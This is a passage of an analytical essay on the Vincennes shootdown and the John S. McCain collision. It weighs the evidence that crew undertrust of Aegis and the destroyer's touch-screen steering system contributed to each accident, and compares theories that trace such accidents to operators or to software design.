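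The clearest sign of high trust in Aegis comes from the nearby frigate USS Sides. According to *The Fog of War*, a Navy historical account (Cox, 2018), Commander David Carlson of the Sides pointed his missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter react. The aircraft did not react, sent out no signals typical of an F-14, and was climbing, so he concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had better information than he did.

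Carlson knew that the Vincennes had excellent data, but he wrongly assumed that its crew was reading them correctly. He was only one officer, and he had not trained on Aegis with Rogers's crew, but his silence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Navy as a whole distrusted the system in 1988.

Cox also states as fact that Rogers asked about the airliner by its old track number and got an answer about a US Navy jet, though the surviving recordings do not settle whether this happened. If Cox is right, Rogers believed what he heard, so this account, like Kania's, is far from a case of undertrust.

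### From misreading to rejection

In their 2026 paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They write that Aegis correctly identified the flight as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Their only source is the 2024 brief, which shares an author with the paper. The brief's source for a similar claim is Tingle's *The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (2018), a magazine article published 30 years after the accident.

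The claim became stronger as it was retold. In 2024, Kahn and colleagues wrote that the crew "did not seem to recognize" what Aegis had found, and mentioned in a note that research on the incident pointed to the interface's design and to confirmation bias. By 2026, the claim was that the crew had rejected the output. The difference matters because a person who never recognises an output cannot be averse to it. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* said that the crew had misinterpreted data from Aegis, and Time said that sailors had misread it.

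Algorithm aversion also requires an algorithm that gives advice, and Aegis gave none about whether Flight 655 was civilian. The air-defence adviser said he "reacted to people", but this doesn't necessarily mean he preferred human judgment, because those people were supposed to be reading Aegis for him.

### The four conditions for undertrust

Aegis never identified the aircraft as civilian, so that supposed identification fails the first condition. That leaves the altitude and the transponder code. The tactical information coordinator is the best person to consider, because he had both on his console and reported a descent.

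| Condition | Altitude | Transponder code |
|---|---|---|
| The output was correct | Yes | Yes |
| It reached him | It was on his console, but he may not have read it | Yes |
| The machine's record warranted reliance | Probably | Probably, but not for telling civil aircraft from military ones |
| He set it aside because he doubted the machine | No evidence | No sign of it: a fighter could have sent the same code |

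The third condition is less certain than later accounts suggest. The tapes show that Aegis measured the altitude accurately that morning, and the radar on the Sides also showed a climb. But one accurate track doesn't establish how much trust the altitude display deserved, and Crowe calls the engagement one of the Navy's first experiences with Aegis under battle conditions. To judge that, we would need results from many tests and exercises, preferably in crowded waters close to land. Those results would probably favour Aegis, since nothing in the investigation suggests that its altitude readings were often wrong.

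On the present evidence, the case for undertrust fails on the fourth condition. If the coordinator misread the distance as the altitude, he did not reject the altitude at all. If expectation distorted what he saw, he rejected correct data, but not because he thought the machine was wrong. The air-defence adviser's case also fails the second condition, because he never looked at his read-out. Ignoring it out of doubt could still count as rejecting the whole display, but he said he ignored it because he had confidence in his colleagues.

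Overtrust describes the crew's use of Aegis no better, because the system's output was correct. It partly describes their use of the remote control indicator, where men relied too heavily on one brief reply. A single label for the whole accident is likely to mislead, because a crew can trust one device too much and misread another in the same few minutes.

Some of these men may still have doubted Aegis. Course materials from before July 1988 could show whether the Navy taught its operators to be sceptical of the system, but someone would also have to show that this crew had studied them. Reports of the crew's behaviour in earlier exercises would be more useful, particularly if operators had ignored read-outs or complained that altitudes were wrong. The best evidence of undertrust would be a recording of the internal voice circuit in which even one sailor said, before the launch, that he didn't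 believe the altitude on his display.

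## Did distrust of the steering system contribute to the USS John S. McCain collision?

The evidence of doubt is better for the John S. McCain than for the Vincennes, where the investigation quotes no sailor who doubted Aegis before the ship fired its missiles. The John S. McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, told investigators that he preferred to steer with some of the computer's functions switched off, and explained why. The mode he chose made possible the first mistake in the sequence that led to the collision.

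The two main official accounts are a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, and the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The NTSB adopted its report in June 2019. The Navy released its account in November 2017, with a timeline precise to the second. Neither inquiry is fully public. The Navy restricted parts of the NTSB report and kept its own internal investigations confidential because of possible lawsuits. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporters for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, later read a confidential Navy report and transcripts that nobody had reported on before.

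### The consoles

In 2016 technicians replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, built by Northrop Grumman. It put the controls for the rudders and propellers on touch screens and combined them with radar and digital charts. The Navy hoped that as few as three sailors could run a bridge that had sometimes held a dozen or more.

The helmsman steered with a wheel and could also set the ship's speed with sliders on his screen. If the captain wanted to divide the work, a second sailor controlled the speed from the neighbouring station, called the lee helm. Sailors could also steer from other stations on the bridge and from aft steering, a compartment near the stern.

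The McCain had two propeller shafts, one on each side, and a sailor had to transfer control of them one at a time through a menu. The two throttle sliders were normally "ganged", so that moving one moved the other. Transferring a shaft broke that link, and someone then had to tick a box to restore it.

In the normal mode, called computer-assisted manual, steering passed from one station to another only if sailors at both stations pressed a button. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any other steering station could take control alone. Miller and colleagues explain that this was meant for emergencies, so that sailors elsewhere could take over without waiting for approval if an attack destroyed the bridge.

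Backup manual mode was one of the new system's modes, so the crew still worked with the same screens and menus after the captain chose it.

### Four minutes in the Singapore Strait

On 21 August 2017 the McCain was approaching Singapore before dawn, in one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world. At about 04:35 local time, according to Miller and colleagues, the navigation system raised a false alarm. Within about a minute, Sanchez ordered a switch from automatic steering to backup manual.

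The McCain's navigator, operations officer and second-in-command had advised the captain to bring additional, specially qualified sailors to the bridge early. He scheduled them for 06:00, about 40 minutes after the ship entered the strait, because he wanted his crew to get another hour of rest.

At about 05:19 Sanchez noticed the helmsman struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the speed. The helmsman had steered the ship by himself only six times before. Sanchez ordered him to keep steering and told another sailor to take over speed control at the lee helm. Nobody had discussed this change beforehand, and the helmsman could remember practising it only once or twice.

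The McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC, which was on its left and travelling at about half its speed. The times and figures below come from the Navy's timeline.

| Time | Event | Heading | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm takes control of steering, and the rudders move to the centre | | |
| 05:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the left shaft | | |
| 05:21:00 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering, with the tanker 582 yards away | 229° | 18.6 |
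| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the right shaft | 216° | 18.4 |
| 05:22:07 | The left shaft begins to slow, but the right shaft does not | | |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control, with the tanker about 368 yards away | 194° | 15.8 |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes control back | | |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the two shafts | 183° | 13.8 |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | | |
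| 05:23:44 | The turn has almost stopped | 177° | 11.8 |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker hits the McCain's left side | | |

The crew meant to transfer only speed control at 05:20:39, but steering control moved too, and nobody has established how. The three sailors at the console all denied touching anything that could have transferred steering. The system's logs show no malfunction, and the Board concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken steering control by mistake. Backup manual mode would have allowed one person to do this alone.

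In computer-assisted mode, a sailor at the other station would have had to accept the transfer. That step would probably have stopped it, but the sailors were expecting a transfer of some kind, and a tired sailor with little practice might have accepted the wrong request.

### Why the ship turned

The rudders worked throughout. Before the transfer, the helmsman had been holding them 1 to 4 degrees to the right to counter the current. When steering shifted to the lee helm, the rudders moved to the centre, so the ship began to drift left. The lee helmsman could have corrected this, but he did not know he was steering.

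The unequal thrust then made the turn much faster. The boatswain's mate, who supervised both sailors, had transferred control of the left shaft to the lee helm when the helmsman called out that he had lost steering. Someone then ordered the boatswain's mate to announce the emergency over the ship's intercom, and he did not transfer the right shaft. Control of the right shaft reached the lee helm more than a minute later. By then the shafts were no longer ganged (controlled together), although the lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to gang them.

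Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman moved his slider, but only the left shaft slowed, to 44 revolutions a minute, while the right shaft stayed at 87. The stronger push on the right side swung the bow to the left. When the second-in-command saw that the ship was not slowing as it should, Sanchez ordered 5 knots. The left shaft slowed further but the right did not, which made the imbalance worse.

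The Navy's figures show roughly how much the centred rudders and the unequal thrust each contributed to the turn. In the 64 seconds after the helmsman's report, with the rudders centred and the thrust equal, the ship turned about 13 degrees. In the next 80 seconds, with the thrust unequal for nearly all of that time, it turned about 33 degrees. The centred rudders were still contributing, so not all of the 33 degrees came from the propellers.

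The sailor in aft steering made one more mistake by taking control without checking the rudder position set on his console, which was 33 degrees to the left. The rudders briefly moved left before he could turn them right.

Backup manual mode explains the lost steering but not the unequal thrust, which the Board lists separately. The two were connected, though, because the helmsman's belief that he had lost steering led to the interruption of the handover of shaft control and to Sanchez's decision to slow the ship.

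### What the screens showed

The displays correctly showed most of what the crew needed to know. The screens at the helm and the lee helm each had a box that named the station in control of steering. Miller and colleagues describe the box as small, with green text slightly larger than the 12-point type common in word processors. Neither of the sailors at these stations realised during the emergency that the lee helm had control.

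The rudder display was also right. Sanchez recalled staring at it in confusion because it showed the rudders at zero while the ship was turning hard to the left. His second-in-command remembered wondering, "Why are we turning?" Neither man is on record as doubting the display. If they believed it, they had to conclude that something other than the rudders was turning the ship, and the propellers were the obvious candidate.

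The bridge displays also showed the speed of each shaft. Soule, in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a commentary on the official reports, notes that the Board's investigators visited a similar destroyer and could see these displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. On the McCain, nobody noticed the mismatch in shaft speeds for more than a minute.

The crew also misunderstood the emergency controls. The first step after a loss of steering was to press a large red button, which gave control to the station where it was pressed. The helmsman and many others on the ship thought it would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for the ship's safe navigation, skipped this step because she thought the system was already in backup manual mode.

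According to Professional Mariner, a trade magazine that quotes the Board's report, the accidental transfer had also changed the steering mode from backup manual to computer-assisted. She was wrong about the current mode, though she would have been right a minute earlier, and nothing suggests that she doubted what the system displayed.

Professional Mariner reports that nobody pressed the red button on the bridge. Miller and colleagues write that a sailor pressed it at about 05:23:16 and mistakenly took control away from aft steering. On either account, pressing the button when the helmsman first reported the problem would have restored control of steering and probably prevented the collision, as the Board concluded.

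### The Board's findings

NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures. It lists three contributing factors: the bridge team lost track of the situation, did not follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering, and was operating in backup manual mode.

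The chief petty officer responsible for teaching sailors to use the steering system had himself received at most an hour of instruction on it. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with different controls. On the day the boatswain's mate arrived, Sanchez signed his qualification. Sailors could qualify at the helm without showing that they could transfer steering or thrust between stations, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to do it.

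The crew were also tired. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24. The lee helmsman said he had not slept at all that night.

None of the Board's 27 findings, which PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints, concerns the crew's trust in the steering system. One finding is that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely, and another is that the decision to rearrange the controls so close to other ships increased the risk.

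Singapore's transport ministry blamed the destroyer's crew for a "series of missteps", according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, but also found that the tanker's crew had done too little. The Board, by contrast, concluded that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time, partly because the McCain never announced by radio that it had lost steering.

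### Why the captain chose backup manual mode

The case that distrust played a part comes mainly from Miller and colleagues, who write that Sanchez came to distrust the navigation system, especially for delicate manoeuvres. By March 2017 his engineers were calling it "unstable", with "multiple and cascading failures regularly". In August it raised alerts on 63 occasions, about three a day before the collision, and most of them concerned the steering. Programmers were waiting in Singapore to give the system a full check.

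Sanchez told investigators that he had discussed the system with two other captains in Japan and all three thought its automated functions were too complex to use in crowded waters. He said, "I'm a dinosaur, maybe, but that's why I do it."

According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), Sanchez told the Board that he used backup manual mode because it provided a "more direct form of communication" between the steering and the console, and because his crew were more comfortable with it. He did not give the recent faults as a reason. Other captains had told him they preferred the mode in certain situations, and it was commonly used on similar ships.

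Miller and colleagues write that Sanchez "had lost faith in the technology" after months of false alarms, but those are their words, not his. None of the statements they quote from him connects the alarms to his choice of mode, and he did not answer their questions. They may have had other evidence, since they read transcripts that they quote only in part. But the Board interviewed him and did not draw the same connection.

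He told investigators that he and his crew had been comfortable in backup manual mode since the sea trial after the system was installed, well before the 63 alerts in August and probably before his engineers called the system unstable. This suggests that he already preferred that mode, and the alerts may have strengthened the habit.

The timing fits more than one explanation. He changed mode within about a minute of a false alarm, which looks like a reaction to it. But the ship was also approaching land and heavy traffic, and at 04:37 it began a series of turns to avoid other vessels. Any captain might have switched off automatic steering at that point. That doesn't explain why he chose backup manual over computer-assisted manual, but his usual practice is enough to explain that choice.

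### Other signs of distrust

Miller and colleagues also report that touch screens were sometimes disabled so that accidental taps would not move the rudder. Their source, a former Navy technician, said that technicians did this and did not attribute it to the McCain's sailors, so it is weak evidence that the crew rejected its equipment. Guarding against accidental taps is also a sensible response to a known problem.

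There is also no good evidence that the McCain's crew habitually ignored fault notices. Most of the August alerts were resolved quickly. The second-in-command told investigators that the crew usually restarted the system because few technicians on board understood it. Restarting the system without diagnosing the fault may be poor maintenance, but it means the crew took the alert seriously enough to act.

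The helmsman's interview with ProPublica suggests that he did not distrust the steering system. He said he had felt confident using it to control the ship's speed and heading, although he did not understand many of the functions on the screen. If anything, he was too confident in his ability to work it.

At about 05:20, supervisors on the bridge reported that the Automatic Identification System display, which shows the positions that ships broadcast by radio, was cluttered and "useless". They were complaining that they couldn't read it, and with so many ships nearby they may well have been right. The remark would be evidence of undertrust only if the display had been useful.

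At about 04:36, sailors also switched one of the ship's radars from automatic to manual tracking of other vessels. The Navy's timeline doesn't include a reason. The sailors may have doubted the automatic tracking, or they may have been following a routine for crowded waters. Navy officials had known since 2014 that one component of the navigation system could malfunction if it tracked more than 150 ships, and had told crews to delete some tracks before the total got that high.

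### Did the false alarms make a steering failure easier to believe?

Distrust could also help explain why the officers accepted the helmsman's report that he had lost steering, which the Navy criticises them for not questioning. Miller and colleagues describe Sanchez and his second-in-command concentrating on the steering controls, which "had failed so often before". A crew that expects its steering to fail is less likely to ask whether somebody else has control of it.

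The McCain's officers had heard many false alarms about steering and then believed a sailor's false report, which is nearly the reverse of the "cry wolf" effect. The alarms may have led them to distrust the steering, when it would have been more accurate to distrust the alarms.

There is little direct evidence that distrust of the steering system contributed to the collision, and the Board's findings do not cover this kind of undertrust. Crew members told the Board that none of the faults in the days before the collision had caused a loss of steering. The helmsman had also turned the wheel with no effect, which would persuade most people that the steering had failed. Lack of training is a simpler explanation, because officers who had rarely practised transferring control would be slow to suspect a mistaken transfer even if they trusted the system.

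### Was distrust reasonable?

Anyone who distrusted this system had good reasons. It had started to crash when combining radar images with data from the navigation computer. Technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce the fault, but told Sanchez that the "potential for these types of failures is inherent". Because of staff shortages, the Navy had waived the requirement to carry a technician specially trained in the system.

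The documentation was also poor. The manual on board was three years out of date. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* says the Navy's manual does not fully explain how to split steering and thrust between stations in backup manual mode, and never mentions the control that gangs the shafts. Soule notes that the written procedures did not warn about actions that would automatically separate the shafts.

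The Navy and the manufacturer both defended the system. A Navy spokesman told ProPublica there was "no single cause" and blamed human error made worse by complacency and overconfidence. The steering did not malfunction that night, but a captain has to judge a system by its whole record.

A poor overall record does not settle whether it was reasonable to distrust computer-assisted steering. False alarms are a stronger reason to doubt the alarms than to doubt the steering mode, particularly if no recent alarm had involved a real loss of steering. Sanchez may have let failures in one part of the system lower his trust in another, which Lee and See would call low specificity. But the phrase "multiple and cascading failures" suggests that problems in one part could spread, in which case his caution would have been justified.

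Deciding between these readings requires knowing how often each mode caused trouble on all the destroyers that used the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computer-assisted steering failed once in 1,000 hours and backup manual mode led to an accidental transfer once in 5,000. If the two problems were equally dangerous, Sanchez would have been right to choose backup manual, even though an accidental transfer preceded the collision. With the rates reversed, he would have been wrong. The Board evidently thought computer-assisted steering was safer, because it recommended that these destroyers use backup manual only in emergencies. But it based this on the safeguard against accidental transfers, and its published findings do not compare failure rates.

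### Distrust and misunderstanding

Sanchez called the automated functions too complex to use in crowded waters. That judgment was as much about his crew's abilities as about the machine. A captain may believe that an automated function works perfectly and still avoid it because he expects his sailors to press the wrong button, and that expectation would have been accurate for this crew.

His remark about a "more direct form of communication" comes closer to doubt about the machine. It suggests that he wanted less computing between the wheel and the rudders, presumably because less could go wrong.

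Neither reason takes account of the safeguard he gave up. Miller and colleagues write that the danger of backup manual mode was not clear to him, or even to the Navy. He knew he was switching off some automation, but apparently did not realise that any other station could then take the steering without permission. He may therefore have judged the reliability of computer-assisted steering correctly and still made the wrong choice, because he underestimated the risk of backup manual mode.

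Nobody seems to have asked him what he would have done if someone had explained this risk to him. If he would have used computer-assisted mode, the problem was ignorance, and better training would have solved it. If he would have kept using backup manual mode because he still expected the computer to fail, the problem was at least partly distrust.

The sailors' errors are easier to classify as misunderstanding than as distrust. The helmsman did not know what the red button did, and the officer of the deck was wrong about the steering mode. The lee helmsman did not realise that he had control of the steering or that the shafts were being controlled separately. There is no record of any of them seeing the correct information and refusing to believe it.

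### The four conditions applied

The captain declined to use a whole function, so his decision meets the first of the four conditions for undertrust if that function would have worked.

| Condition | Computer-assisted steering, which the captain declined | The displays of steering control and shaft speed |
|---|---|---|
| The output was correct | Probably: the steering had no malfunction that night | Yes |
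| It reached the operator | He knew about the mode, but apparently not about its safeguard | It was on display, but nobody seems to have taken it in |
| The record warranted reliance | Disputed | Unknown, though nothing suggests that these readings were often wrong |
| He set it aside because he doubted the machine | Possibly in part | No evidence |

The crew's failure to use the displays does not count as undertrust. The captain's choice of mode might, and the evidence for it is stronger than any from the Vincennes, because he chose not to use an automated function and explained why. But his choice does not meet the third condition, since the system had a record that would have worried any careful captain. On the fourth condition, his stated reasons mix doubt about the machine with comfort, habit and concern about complexity.

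On a cautious reading, distrust may have contributed to the choice of backup manual mode, which in turn contributed to the collision. This does not establish undertrust, because the distrust may have been deserved. Poor training and confusing controls better explain most of the sequence, including the unequal thrust and the unused red button.

Scholars do not appear to have explicitly used the collision as a case of undertrust. Miller and colleagues come closest, but they are journalists, and they present the captain's distrust as a reasonable response to a bad system. *Machine Failing* discusses the McCain at length as an example of flawed software development.

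### What the Navy changed

After the collision, the Navy kept the navigation system and sent every destroyer new instructions for it. The instructions warned that crews could transfer control by accident or lose track of which station had it. They also required captains to assign steering and speed control to different sailors whenever they used the system, as Sanchez had been trying to do at 05:19. In autumn 2018, a second set of instructions required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

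The Board made seven recommendations, including that the Navy limit backup manual mode to emergencies, write proper procedures for shifting steering and thrust, make sailors demonstrate those skills before qualifying, and adopt international standards for rest. The Navy replied that it had already carried out more than 100 reforms, some of which went further than the Board's proposals, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019).

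The Navy decided in August 2019 to return to physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) attributes the decision to opposition from the fleet. The screen layout was another problem. It varied between ships of the same class, so a sailor who changed ships might have to search for something as basic as the heading.

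The fleet's opposition is evidence that crews disliked touch screens, but not that they thought the screens were inaccurate. Sailors can feel a lever's position without looking at it, and they can easily notice unequal thrust when two levers are in different positions. A crew could prefer levers for these reasons even if every number on the screen were correct.

Physical throttles make it less likely that a sailor will slow one shaft and leave the other running, but they don't stop steering from passing to the wrong station. To prevent that, the Board wanted crews to go back to computer-assisted mode, which has a two-person check. In effect, destroyer crews would get simpler speed controls and rely more on the computer for steering.

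In December 2019, Miller and colleagues reported that the Navy would put physical throttles and simplified touch screens on new destroyers and refit 32 existing ones over the next seven years, until about the end of 2026. Installation was due to begin in summer 2020. Some current and former officials told the reporters that this was too slow because crews would have to keep using the old controls in the meantime.

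## Do the two accidents show a failure of operators or of design?

After each accident, officials announced changes to the equipment and new measures for crews, so they evidently saw both as part of the problem. Undertrust explains an accident by the crew's behavior, so it becomes less convincing the more the equipment was to blame. Scholars have used both accidents to build general theories of where such failures begin.

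### Three theories of accidents

According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. No organisation can fully meet the demands of both, because tight coupling requires central control to stop small faults from spreading quickly, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied the theory to accidents in the control of nuclear weapons. In 1979, for example, US warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after a training tape and a brief circuit failure coincided.

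High reliability organisation theory gives more reason for hope. Its supporters studied organisations that run dangerous technology safely, including the crews of US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. They attribute this safety to habits such as deferring to whoever has the most expertise, learning from failures, and moving authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. Experienced operators may also depart from a procedure to keep the system safe.

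Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories begin their analysis too late. They examine how a military runs a system it already has, but many of the decisions that make software safe or dangerous come years earlier, when contractors write it. He calls his alternative software development lifecycle theory.

| Theory | Decisions that matter most | What sets off an accident | What would make one less likely |
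|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | The system's design and how the military runs it | Parts interact in ways nobody expected | Simpler systems with more slack |
| High reliability organisations | Training and daily operation | Operators fail to contain a mistake | Experienced crews that learn from failures |
| Software development lifecycle | The contract and the first specification | Nobody has fixed a predictable problem | Advice from users early in development |

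### From late feedback to an accident

Ding blames the waterfall model, in which a contractor writes down everything the software must do, then designs, builds and tests it, in that order. The sailors or soldiers who will use the system usually can't comment until testing, when changes are expensive. He argues that the method leads to accidents in three ways.

One explanation is that engineers produce confusing displays because they don't learn how people use them under pressure. Matt Jaffe, who wanted Aegis to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, worked for RCA, the company that won the main Aegis contract in 1969. He recalls that RCA sent the Navy a specification, and that the Navy then met with RCA once, for a few hours.

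Late feedback also leaves some hazards undiscovered, because they appear only in realistic use. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found many weaknesses in the tests of Aegis at RCA's site in New Jersey. The site was on land, it could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one on ships. Test threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that one was due when other aircraft left. The auditors finished their interviews in March 1988, before the Vincennes accident, so hindsight could not have influenced the answers.

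These tests also matter for judging undertrust. If a crew knew that the next aircraft would be a threat, the test could not measure how often they would mistake an airliner for one, so a good score would have given them little idea how much to rely on their own use of Aegis near a busy coast.

Finally, users may report a fault when it is too late to fix it cheaply. According to the analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding cites, testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error behind the Tornado shootdown. Nobody corrected the fault or covered it in the crews' training.

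Jaffe's story fits this argument less well than it appears. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and he was pressing for the altitude indicator in the mid-1970s, years before the Vincennes went to sea. So RCA had advice from someone with a user's experience while the system was still in development, but by Jaffe's account his boss would not listen. Earlier feedback does not help if managers reject it. The story is also Jaffe's own recollection, and the shootdown has since made his advice look good.

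### Which evidence separates the theories?

According to Ding, the strongest evidence for his theory would be a fault that people already knew about, that did not make the system more complex, and that more training could not have dealt with.

One of his examples comes close. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision if the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long. The failure had little to do with complexity. However, an order to restart the computer at fixed intervals would also have contained the fault, so better field procedures might have saved the soldiers.

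The McCain's throttles raise the same difficulty. Putting them on a touch screen went against Defense Department standards and the principles of the Navy's own human factors engineers, whom nobody consulted. So the problem was predictable. But a crew that had practised moving control between stations could probably have avoided the collision even with those screens, so the accident also supports the high reliability theory.

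The theories explain the reused track number on the Vincennes differently. If someone asked for the airliner by its old number and got data about a different aircraft, a normal accident theorist can call that an unforeseeable coincidence. Ding replies that engineers who let a computer change track numbers by itself should have foreseen the confusion and added an alert. His reply is persuasive, but nobody has established that the mix-up affected the decision to fire.

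His best argument against the high reliability theory concerns Commander Sanchez, who had grown used to steering the McCain in backup manual mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. According to the theory, operators make a system safer when they are free to work around standard procedures, but Sanchez's workaround removed a safeguard. Supporters of the theory can reasonably answer that they would trust such departures only to people with expert knowledge, and that Sanchez apparently did not know what the mode allowed other stations to do.

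Ding accepts that each accident had several overlapping causes, so he also asks whether decisions during development made the system complex or left its operators unable to manage it. They probably did in all three accidents, but this second test is too easy to pass. Somebody designs every machine before anyone operates it, so an investigator who goes back far enough will always find a design decision.

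### The Kabul airlift

Ding contrasts the accidents with the successful Kabul airlift of August 2021, in which the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops its tools through repeated cycles of testing and user feedback.

The planners directed 2,627 flights, far more than the software was meant to handle, and it began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours, the engineers had made several fixes based on users' comments. Ding cites a Kessel Run leader who said, in effect, that software delivered all at once at the end of a project could not have changed so quickly. The programme that Kessel Run replaced, which Lockheed Martin began in 2006, had involved users very little even after ten years.

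In Ding's view, neither older theory would have predicted this. The airlift was complex and rushed, which should have made an accident likely, and too short for people to develop the habits of a highly reliable organisation.

He acknowledges that the software had been shown to work in only one mission rather than over years of use, and that a mistake would have had milder consequences than a mistaken missile launch. An aircraft might have taken off without refuelling support and had to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He thinks a method that does without a full specification may be unsuitable for nuclear command and control.

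The Kabul airlift is good evidence that engineers who stay in touch with users can repair software quickly, but much weaker evidence that such contact prevents accidents. The engineers had hours to make repairs, whereas Captain Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. No comparable airlift used waterfall software, so we can't tell how much worse Kabul would have gone with it. Much of the praise also comes from people who led the operation or built the software.

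### What a bad display does to the idea of undertrust

The Aegis consoles showed altitude as a bare number that was easy to misread, and an operator who misreads a correct value, or can't find it, has not doubted the machine. An investigator who knows only that the number was correct and that the operator reported the opposite could easily blame the operator's attitude for a problem that engineers created years earlier. The psychologist Richard Pew made a similar point to Congress after the shootdown. He testified that engineers decide what to automate while defining a system's basic architecture, and that they need better ways to consider the operator at that stage.

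A bad display can also discourage people from using a machine they trust. If checking a reading takes mental arithmetic, asking a colleague is quicker, and the Vincennes's air-defence adviser did rely on colleagues.

Design and attitude can both contribute. Ding writes that operators of the McCain's type of steering system told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled its touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. They also ignored fault notices because the displays were hard to interpret. ProPublica's reporters made a narrower claim, based on a former technician's account. If Ding's claim is right, the design led sailors to switch off or ignore parts of the system. Months of struggling with such a screen could also lead a sailor to doubt everything on it, including correct readings. The design would then have caused her undertrust, so finding a design fault does not rule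 out undertrust.

There is one such hint from the Vincennes. According to a Newsweek investigation that Ding cites, the ship's tactical officer "was uncomfortable with computers", and a fellow officer said that he stuck notes to his screen. If so, he was not making full use of it. But this account is second-hand, and people can be uncomfortable with computers without thinking the readings are wrong. Ding mentions it as a sign of inexperience and does not connect it to the false reports of a descent.

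The display can't be the whole explanation either. The Vincennes had been patrolling since the beginning of June in a region with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, according to Fogarty. Its crew used the same consoles throughout and did not fire on an airliner until 3 July. Something about that morning must have made the display's weakness matter. The earlier patrols don't show that the display was good enough for combat, though. Cox notes that no Aegis cruiser had operated inside the Gulf before, and the crew had never been in combat.

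### The same aircraft from the USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides is the closest available comparison to the Vincennes. Its crew had almost the same information through the data link and had heard the same report of an F-14.

In a case study from the U.S. Naval Institute, Commander David Carlson recalled that he accepted the F-14 label but judged the aircraft harmless. In another version, he recognised an airliner. By his own account, he saw the aircraft on the console at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots, then looked again and saw that it had climbed. It was also slow and well within range of his missiles, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. When he heard that Rogers meant to shoot, he went through his reasons again before deferring to the Aegis cruiser.

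Carlson therefore judged the threat correctly despite having the wrong identification. The label did not make the shootdown inevitable, and an officer who looked at the altitude twice could tell the aircraft was climbing.

The Sides and the Vincennes were in such different situations that comparing them can't show that the Vincennes crew simply lacked Carlson's good sense, or how much the Aegis display contributed. The Sides was not an Aegis ship, so its crew read the data on different consoles. They were not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was going to pass them at a distance, which Fogarty lists among Carlson's reasons for not seeing it as a threat.

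Information also got lost on the Sides, a calmer ship with different equipment. In Fogarty's timeline, one of its operators decided at about 06:51, three minutes before the launch, that the transponder code belonged to an Iranian pilgrim flight. Another sailor remembered that they had reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, but the officer did not recall hearing it. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the identification later, at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. Either way, Carlson did not learn of it until after the airliner had been shot down. He later said that he might have warned Rogers if his men had come forward. Neither distrust of a machine nor the Aegis display explains why the correct identification did not reach Carlson in time.

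The Sides crew misremembered some of the data too. One man recalled a speed of 480 knots, though the aircraft never exceeded 385, and others gave the transponder code as 6707 or 6710 instead of 6760. No disaster followed from these errors, so nobody has had to explain them by stress, bad design or distrust. Some of the Vincennes crew's false memories may also be ordinary mistakes.

Carlson offered a different explanation in 1989, writing that the Vincennes was known for its aggressive behaviour and that officers called it "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. The U.S. Naval Institute case study also argues that Rogers created much of the time pressure himself by racing towards the gunboats for half an hour. If so, the tight coupling came partly from a captain's choice, and a slower approach might have given someone time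 to check the altitude. Rogers denied that his crew had been looking for trouble. Carlson was not neutral either, since he had publicly criticised Rogers for years and accepted some responsibility for the outcome.

### What a few accidents can show

Ding chose accidents that other scholars had explained with the older theories, which makes them a fair test of whether his theory adds anything. But he also chose them because they ended badly, and the waterfall model was the usual way to develop military software. If waterfall projects produced 90 percent of such software and the method had no effect on safety, three accidents picked at random would all involve waterfall software 73 percent of the time. Showing that the method is dangerous would require comparing accident rates for systems developed in different ways.

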